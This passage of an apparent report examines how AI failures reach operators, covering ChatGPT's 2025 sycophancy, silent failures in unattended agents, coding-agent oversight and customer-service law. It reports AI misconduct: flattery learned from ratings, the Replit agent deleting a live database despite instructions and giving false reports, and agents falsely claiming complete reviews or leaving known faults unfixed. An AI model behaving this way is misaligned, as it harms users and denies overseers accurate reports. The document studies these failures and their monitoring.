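Ratings can also mislead an operator when people do give them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

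Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. The company also gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured flattery.

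OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check on this problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the new training had taught the model to earn. People inside the company had noticed and reported the failure before the launch, but the decision-makers didn't think the reports were strong enough to delay it.

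The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become fawning. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, said several journalists had contacted him about the change. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

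Users had therefore both rewarded the flattery and exposed it. This may be because someone who presses thumbs-up is reacting to one pleasant answer, while people who compare answers online can see the assistant praising everybody's ideas, including the bad ones. The sudden change also made the flattery easier to notice, since users could remember how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. They would have had much more trouble noticing if the model had become slightly more flattering each month.

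OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for flattery before each release and to block releases based on testers' doubts, even when the measurements look good. The last promise matters most because OpenAI's measurements had looked good for this release too.

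In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that could lead users to false beliefs or to actions at odds with their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude to write their romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users may like handing over such decisions, so a high rating doesn't prove that they were harmed. But an operator that trained its assistant on these ratings would encourage such conversations whether or not they harmed users.

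### AI models that read the transcripts

The best reason for optimism is that operators no longer have to wait for users to report failures, because an AI model can read every conversation. The BBN team and the Carnegie Mellon researchers needed people to listen to phone calls, which limited them to small samples.

Operators were inferring failures from users' behaviour well before today's models. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that looked for signs of dissatisfaction, such as users interrupting an answer. If a user then reworded the request and it worked, the system took the meaning of the second request as the correct meaning of the first, and used the pair to retrain Alexa. In a comparison of 2,000 requests, the retrained version interpreted 367 better and 196 worse,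 with most of the rest unchanged. Nobody had to file a complaint or label the training examples by hand, but the system learned the right meaning only from people who tried again.

Researchers can use current models to look for subtler problems. *Who's in Charge?* used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations, and researchers read conversations only where users had given permission. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. A person who checked 430 conversations, the number of calls behind one result in the Pittsburgh bus line test, would probably have found no such case.

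Even by reading everything, the researchers could identify actual harm only when users mentioned it in the same conversation, and they couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. Some users, for example, said they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged expressed no regret, so they may not have known that anything was wrong.

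Automated review also produces false alarms, and these matter more as the assistant improves. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful conversations. The table shows what it would find in 100,000 conversations.

| | Assistant that fails 40% of the time | Assistant that fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| Successes flagged by mistake | 3,000 | 4,750 |
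| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 46% |
| Failures missed | 8,000 | 1,000 |

With the better assistant, more than half the flags are false, and an operator that only counted flags would estimate the failure rate at 8.75% instead of 5%. To correct the estimate, the operator needs people to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and some users to report later whether the answer turned out to be right.

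The example assumes that the reviewer spots both assistants' failures equally well, which is doubtful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how well AI models recognise mistakes that they or similar models can't fix. A model inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult prompts. In one answer, it removed the condition from a database command, so that the command would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with feedback from a simulated user explaining the error and once without.

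The researchers took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. It chose correctly 81% of the time when a small model, Qwen3-8B, had written the answers, but only 55% of the time when the writer was Gemini 3 Flash, a model much closer to it in ability. In the other cases, it chose the answer that was still wrong or called it a tie. Qwen3-8B judged its own answers correctly 68% of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

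The likely explanation is that errors a capable model can't fix alone are also hard for a similar model to recognise. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of the small model's answers. It chose correctly in 88% of the cases where it could fix the error without help and 72% of those where it needed feedback.

In real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro did even worse with Gemini 3 Flash's answers, choosing the version that addressed the user's complaint only 34% of the time. That figure is less reliable because another AI model judged whether each version addressed the complaint, and on real conversations that model agreed with human checkers only slightly more often than chance.

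These tests may also make automated review look worse than it is. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the inserted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But it did badly when the two answers also differed in style and other details, and a reviewer usually reads a single answer with no correct version to compare it with. A reviewer that can look up the facts, run the code or check the answer against the operator's records should do better than one that has only the text.

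An operator can therefore learn things from a user's correction that its AI reviewer would miss, such as what the user meant or which detail was wrong. But these are the corrections that busy users are least likely to write.

Many operators could have a stronger model review some of the conversations their cheaper one handles, perhaps a few thousand a month. A developer can't do this for its most capable model, because it has no better model to use as the reviewer. It can keep the conversations, where users have agreed to that, and review them when a stronger model is available. Potts and Sudhof's labellers did much the same with WildChat, about two years after the conversations took place.

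## AI agents that work unattended

A chat assistant's user is there to read the answer, but many AI agents run overnight or on a timer, with no one approving their steps. The user sees only the finished work. If that work is wrong or never arrives, it may be a long time before anyone notices.

### Twenty-two failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu built and runs on a single Mac. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting notes, making backups and sending digests by chat message. More than 4,000 software tests and 827 other checks guard it.

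Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated checks kept passing. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People discovered about 70% of them by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest, or by noticing that a digest hadn't arrived.

Wu both uses and operates this system. The person who noticed a failure was also affected by it and could fix it, so no report could get lost between user and operator. These conditions are close to ideal for getting failures fixed, yet some failures still lasted for weeks.

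The 60-day failure was in the backups, where the Mac's security settings stopped scheduled jobs from reaching an external drive. The same settings blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Wu counts a failure as silent until a person gets information they can act on, so the 60 days seem to include weeks when Wu knew the backups were failing but not why.

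For months, 67 of the checks ran no code and therefore always passed. Wu found this by deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks already in place would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. Automated checks were therefore better at preventing repeat failures than at finding new ones.

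### How an error page became a crisis

The clearest example is a digest about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was no such crisis. Wu traced the story back through five steps:

1. A nightly job used a language model to pick out themes from about 290 notes. One note contained a malformed character from a web page.
2. The character interrupted the program while it was writing a request to the model. The request went out incomplete, and an error message came back: "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
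3. The job wrote its error messages to the same channel as its results. The next program saved everything from that channel as themes from the notes.
4. The job then asked the model to find connections between the saved themes. The model had error messages to work with, and it composed a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The system sent Wu the analysis as a routine digest.

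Every program after the first error ran as written, so no alarm went off. The most important fix was a three-character change that sent the error messages to a separate channel.

If the digest had contained only the error messages, Wu would have seen the problem immediately. The model turned an obvious failure into one that a reader could catch only by knowing or checking the news. A stronger model might have recognised that its input was error messages, but the job's instructions were to find themes in the input, not to question it.

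Wu counts four incidents of this kind. In another, a system alert entered the chat history, and 36 minutes later the assistant answered an unrelated question by telling Wu to change a security setting. One of the four didn't involve a language model making anything up. When a model call failed, a simple fallback program sent leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that the model had written it.

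### Failing in front of a caller

Callers can usually tell when a phone menu has failed them, because they know what they wanted. Wu hadn't asked about Hugging Face, so Wu had no question to check the answer against. Wu also had to remember that a digest was due to notice that it was missing.

A busy phone menu also has many more people who might notice a fault than a nightly digest with one reader. If 1,000 people a day call a faulty menu and each has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the fault, the operator gets about 50 reports on the first day. If the digest's reader has the same 5% chance each morning, the first report takes 20 days on average.

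One advantage of an unattended agent is that its output and logs can be kept on file. Wu had a language model review each day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but also wrongly reported that some text had been cut off.

### The failures nobody has found

Wu's figures come from one system with one operator over eight weeks. Wu says the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive reader. Claude helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper, and no independent reviewer classified the incidents. Wu has published all 22 reports, so others can check them.

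The study also leaves out every failure that nobody had discovered by the end. In an invented example, 40 silent failures begin during a study, half of them in digests that someone reads and half in background jobs such as backups:

| | In digests | In background jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by reading the output | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Found some other way | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Still undiscovered | 5 | 15 | 20 |

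The study would report 20 failures, 70% of them found by reading. But reading found only 35% of all 40 failures, and none of the ones in background jobs. The study would also understate how long failures stay silent. If the 20 known failures lasted ten days on average and the other 20 have already lasted 30, the study would report an average of ten days when the true average is at least 20. Wu's system had been running for only about three months, so no failure in it could have stayed silent for longer than that.

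### Nineteen public incidents without an alert

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected 36 public incidents and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem. A failure can therefore count as silent even if the operator has heard about it from a customer.

The cases come from court documents, regulators, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press. An outage that sets off an alarm and ends within an hour rarely reaches a court, so the collection probably has too few failures that raised alerts. It also can't include any failure that nobody discovered. These two biases skew the 53% in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

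The labels further weaken the 53% figure. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of testing or monitoring, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents were silent, or 45%. A second engineer labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in every case, but this agreement didn't cover whether the failures were silent. The collection isn't specific to agents, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which wasn't AI. The paper's reference list also gives the wrong authors and title for Wu's study. The collection does show that serious failures often become public without any alarm, but the 53% is weak evidence of how often agents fail silently.

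### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells a service that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was posting online about building an app with Replit's AI agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his complaint that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported the result of a software test.

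The agent then deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes.

Lemkin learned of the deletion from the agent, not from an alarm. The agent first wrote that the database appeared empty, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. When Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database without permission, it said it had. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described this function.

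The agent's reports made the software look better than it was, then made the loss look permanent when it wasn't. The first kind of error seems to be more common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports* (2026) found that 69% of the false claims it studied from coding agents overstated what the agent had achieved. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. The clearer cause is that Replit used the same database for testing and live data.

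Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online, and Replit said it would compensate him. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, and a mode for planning without changing anything. Most public information about the case comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. A user with a smaller audience might have believed the agent, rebuilt the database by hand and never told Replit that its agent was giving false advice about backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he "would have challenged" the agent's account.

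### Reports and records

False reports are also common in tests without dramatic failures. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention that it had skipped files. About 55% of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report.

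Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened them all. The researchers caught the false claims by comparing each report with a log of what the agent had read. An operator with such logs could run the same comparison on every job, without waiting for a user to find a missed defect.

It may also help if the person receiving the work can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from the second version of tau-bench, the customer service test. The agent claimed success in 45% of its failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. In the phone company tasks, where the simulated customer can look at the phone and see whether it works, the figure was 3%. The phone tasks differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that checking made the difference.

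AI models that read only the transcripts were poor at spotting the false claims. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best scored 0.65, even when Advani gave it the full description of the task. The models tended to accept a confident closing message as true.

### Teams that check less

When operators divide a large job among several agents, no one agent is responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same Claude model.

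In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. A manager agent divided the work among the team's eight coding agents, which couldn't contact one another.

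The teams' programs missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

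An AI model then read the transcripts to look for reasons. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. Some wrote that fixing it was another agent's job or argued that it didn't need fixing, and some signed off without mentioning it.

In a statistical analysis, differences in how much the agents checked accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the result could be due to chance. The researchers observed the amount of checking but didn't control it, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that less checking caused the gap.

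They also tried several remedies. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the second.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
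| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having a safety lead closed the gap on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the news task. The most reliable remedy was to have both a lead and a written specification.

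Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. Neither did requiring them to report safety concerns to the manager, probably because an agent has nothing to report if it never runs the test that would reveal the problem. These results come from Claude models on artificial tasks, and Srinivasan and colleagues assumed that the single agent had struck the right balance between safety and cost.

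### When another agent receives the work

An agent that receives faulty work from another agent may simply build on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In half the runs, the first visible symptom appeared at least five steps after the original error. In one system, a coordinating agent often detected trouble, but this didn't lead to an effective response. The study covers only runs that failed, so it can't show how often agents catch each other's mistakes.

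The false claims can also reach the user. Smyth and colleagues found that agents opened more files when they had to delegate part of the review to other agents, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading. They quote Anthropic's warning that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

In principle, agents could report failures better than people do. They can check every item and file a report for each error they find, without taking up a person's time. But an agent may also fix a mistake and continue without reporting it, much as people using a chat assistant fix a bad answer without telling anyone.

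Suppose a research agent sends 1,000 summaries to a writing agent, and 100 contain an error. The writing agent corrects 60 and passes on the other 40, of which users report two. The corrections help users, but the operator hears about only two of the 100 errors. If the number of errors doubles to 200, the operator gets about four reports and could easily dismiss the increase as chance.

If the writing agent logged its corrections, the operator would see them rise from 60 to 120. The BBN team proposed the same kind of alarm for phone menus, based on how often staff had to change a customer number the menu had collected. The operator would have to check a sample of the corrections, since some would be wrong. The log would miss errors the writing agent didn't notice, and there may be more of these if both agents run on the same model.

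## AI coding agents and the people who check them

A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and hands the result to a developer. It usually works for someone who can read the code before using it, unlike an agent that runs unattended overnight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and a smaller one in which 59% did in April 2026.

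In the invented example of the two chatbots, we assumed that people notice a smaller share of a machine's errors as it makes fewer of them. If so, we would expect developers to catch a smaller share of their agents' mistakes as the agents improve.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever a machine can do and leave people to watch it and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skill to do a job by hand if they seldom do it.

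Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation. They had 40 people use a flight simulator on a PC for four half-hour sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed either high or low throughout. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one.

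The researchers reported a difference between systems with steady reliability and systems with changing reliability, and the steady ones included bad systems as well as good ones. People may therefore stop checking a machine once its behaviour settles down, rather than because it is nearly always right, as the result is often taken to mean. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. They missed failures because they had other things to do, as a developer using an agent usually does.

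A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation, from systems that only gathered information to systems that chose an action and carried it out. With more automation, performance tended to be better while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is the maximum) and worse when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of them found that it was worse with more automation. This pattern looked strongest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, which coding agents do all the time, but at most six experiments provide evidence on this.

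These experiments varied how much of the work the machine did, not how often it made mistakes, so they support Bainbridge's worry about people taking over from the machine better than her worry about people noticing its mistakes. Most participants were students in a laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. Large software projects are complex, so evidence from programming itself should count for more.

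### A dangerous command among safe ones

Coding agents can ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they evidently give some decisions more thought than others.

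Anthropic then measured how often people catch a bad request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

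The study suggests that people check less after a long run of harmless requests, and a more reliable agent produces longer runs. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study didn't compare agents that err often with agents that err rarely. Part of the drop may have occurred because testers who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth, and these testers would have missed more commands at any stage. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk.

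The fall from 17% to 5% would affect what people learn about the agent more than it would affect safety. Suppose one agent attempts 1,000 dangerous commands and its users stop 17% of them. A better agent attempts 100, but its users have grown used to safe requests and stop only 5%. The number of dangerous commands that run would fall from 830 to 95, but the number that users catch and can learn from would fall from 170 to 5.

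| | Older agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands attempted | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stopped by users | 170 | 5 |
| Carried out | 830 | 95 |

The better agent carries out almost nine times fewer dangerous commands, so its users are much safer even though they pay less attention. But the number of dangerous commands that users stop falls 34-fold, so counting refusals would exaggerate the improvement, as counting complaints did with the two chatbots.

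Anthropic used the study to argue for "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks commands instead of the user. Anthropic therefore has an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is too large for that interest to explain away. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had caught 15% of those, and six (5%) of the 116 it let through. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too, and adding the testers' judgement would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

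Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. When its classifier blocks a command, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue without the user's help. Users are therefore likely to see fewer near misses, although they may later find a mistake in the finished work.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't make up for approving its actions carelessly, because a command that deletes data or a file read that exposes a password may leave no trace in the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because the heaviest users are also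 the ones who hear about incidents. The sample came from LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey site, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent do more without asking, but also interrupted it more often. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when it starts work until it stops), and experienced users in about 9%.

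A user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, while a user who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Letting the agent run can be a better use of attention. In half an hour, a developer can give 300 permission requests six seconds each or ten finished changes three minutes each, and three minutes is long enough to understand some changes. Reviewing finished changes makes the developer more likely to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, but also more likely to notice too late that it has deleted something.

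The rise in interruptions is only modest evidence that users supervise Claude carefully. Of the interruptions Anthropic examined, only 32% were made to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were made because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help. People who were unhappy with Claude Code may also have quit long before their 750th session, so the users who remained may differ from those who started. The Decoder, a news site, interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

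Data from outside the company gives a similar picture of how often people object. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Much more often, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and about as often when the agent was writing all the code. Developers clearly do object to faults, at least the ones they can see.

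A fall in corrections, like a fall in complaints, is hard to interpret by itself. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that Claude Code had really improved.

### What developers believed about their own speed

Users can notice an agent's individual mistakes and still misjudge how much those mistakes hinder their work. The best evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

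| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 80. The slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even 2% contradicts the developers' belief that AI had saved them time.

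The developers had seen plenty of the AI's faults. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They were also reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. But each developer did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with the AI and without it. If the tool's maker had asked them whether it saved them time, they would sincerely have said yes.

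The models in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is not evidence of whether AI slows developers down now. METR tried to repeat the experiment in late 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, although both results are also consistent with no effect. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

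Newer models have improved further. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two models and asked them to make a program run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

People may still overrate a tool that helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to two times, depending on the question. Seven people put the gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR was able to check public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they knew about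 the 2025 trial.

### Why software is a favourable case

Programming has more automatic ways to detect failures than most work. Many projects automatically test each change before it goes into the main version, and a failed test alerts the developer without anyone having to complain. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports an analysis of 28 million such runs by CircleCI, a company that sells this kind of testing. The share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. AI may have made code worse, or developers may now submit rougher drafts because drafts take so little effort. Either way, many changes fail before they can affect anyone else.

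However, tests catch only what somebody thought to test. The home-built assistant with more than 4,000 tests still had 22 failures that its checks missed. Wu and colleagues cite research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it was correct. This is risky when the agent also wrote the tests, because the code and the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

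The users are also often experts who readily point out mistakes, as the study of ChatGPT conversations suggested. In many companies a second programmer reviews the code, and these reviewers still raise objections. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

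More objections don't necessarily mean that reviewers catch a larger share of the errors, because there may be more errors to catch. Rejection rates can also mislead. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study in which 46% of the fixes that agents proposed to software projects were rejected, but the reasons included irrelevance as well as faulty code. Researchers can calculate the share of errors caught only if they know how many there were, as Anthropic did when it planted the dangerous commands.

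*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) notes that code reviews uncover fewer defects than developers expect, and that human reviewers rarely comment on functional defects, where the program does the wrong thing. Functional defects made up about 43% of the issues raised by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer. Developers accepted many of these reports but also spent time on false alarms. An AI reviewer can therefore make up for a weakness in human review, as long as people keep reading its reports.

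A developer who accepts faulty code often has to fix it, and may spend the next afternoon doing so. Because developers bear much of the burden of these errors, they have a reason to check. They can also trace a fault more easily than a caller can trace one in a phone menu, because software projects normally record every change and who made it.

This fixes the code, but not necessarily the agent. Like people who correct a chat assistant's answer themselves, developers have little reason to tell the agent's maker, and a repair made three weeks later in another program doesn't appear in the conversation with the agent.

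### Late bugs and other people's costs

Security holes fit this pattern badly. A program with one can pass its tests and work perfectly for years, until somebody attacks it. *SWE-chat* counted the vulnerabilities that entered the code under three ways of working:

| Who wrote the code | Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
| The developer alone | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent together | 0.15 |
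| The agent alone ("vibe coding") | 0.47 |

Vulnerabilities were about four times as common when the agent wrote all the code ("vibe coding") as when the developer did. Yet users pushed back on the agent's work about as often when it wrote all the code as when it wrote only part of it. They were presumably correcting faults they could see, such as a button that did nothing. The agent may not account for the whole difference in vulnerabilities, because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project.

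Developers can be wrong about security much as they were wrong about speed. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure, which would give them little reason to check it again.

A bug that appears late may be hard to trace to an agent, because the project's records show who submitted the code but may not show whether a person or a machine wrote it. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) describes itself as the first study of how many bugs in software projects are likely to come from AI-written code. The qualifier "likely" is needed because researchers have to infer who wrote the code. The paper also cites work that identified ten bug patterns in AI-written code that differ from those in human code, and reviewers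 who learned from human mistakes may not look for them.

The extra work of checking can also fall to someone other than the agent's user. Suppose an agent saves a developer 50 minutes on a change, but the code is harder to follow, so a colleague spends an extra hour reviewing it. The team loses ten minutes overall, but the developer saves 50 and would recommend the agent. Chen and Stratton found that code review was a bottleneck after firms adopted agents, and that gains in coding productivity didn't fully turn into more finished software. CircleCI's figures are consistent with this. Activity in its testing system rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main version of the software fell by 7%.

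Colleagues can complain to each other, but the people who use the finished software usually don't know that an agent wrote it. Some people who build software with services such as Replit can't check the code. If one of their apps leaks a customer's address, the customer may never find out where the leak came from. A customer who does find out will complain to the business that runs the app. The agent's maker will hear of it only if the business traces the leak to a piece of code, works out that the agent wrote it and reports it.

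## Laws on reaching a person and on reporting AI incidents

If users can't report a failure, it usually stays hidden until someone has a duty to look for or disclose it. Some laws and proposals give customers a right to reach a member of staff, and others require companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities. As of early December 2026, most of these rules were not yet binding.

### Spain's three-minute rule

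Spain's new customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2025), gives customers a right to speak to a person. It covers suppliers of water, energy, post and passenger transport, whatever their size. It also covers other companies that sell to consumers if they or their corporate group have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in yearly sales or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law names the central government too, but the preamble limits this to cases where a public body acts as a business, so the law probably doesn't cover a tax office.

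A company may use phone menus and chatbots, but they can't be the only way to get help. Customers can ask for a person at any point, and the company must answer 95% of these requests, "on average", in under three minutes. The same standard applies to incoming calls. A call counts as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person, so a company can't meet the standard just by having a machine pick up.

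The words "on average" weaken the rule. If they mean that the quickest 95 of every 100 waits must average less than three minutes, the rule would still be met if 48 of those callers waited one minute and the other 47 waited almost five.

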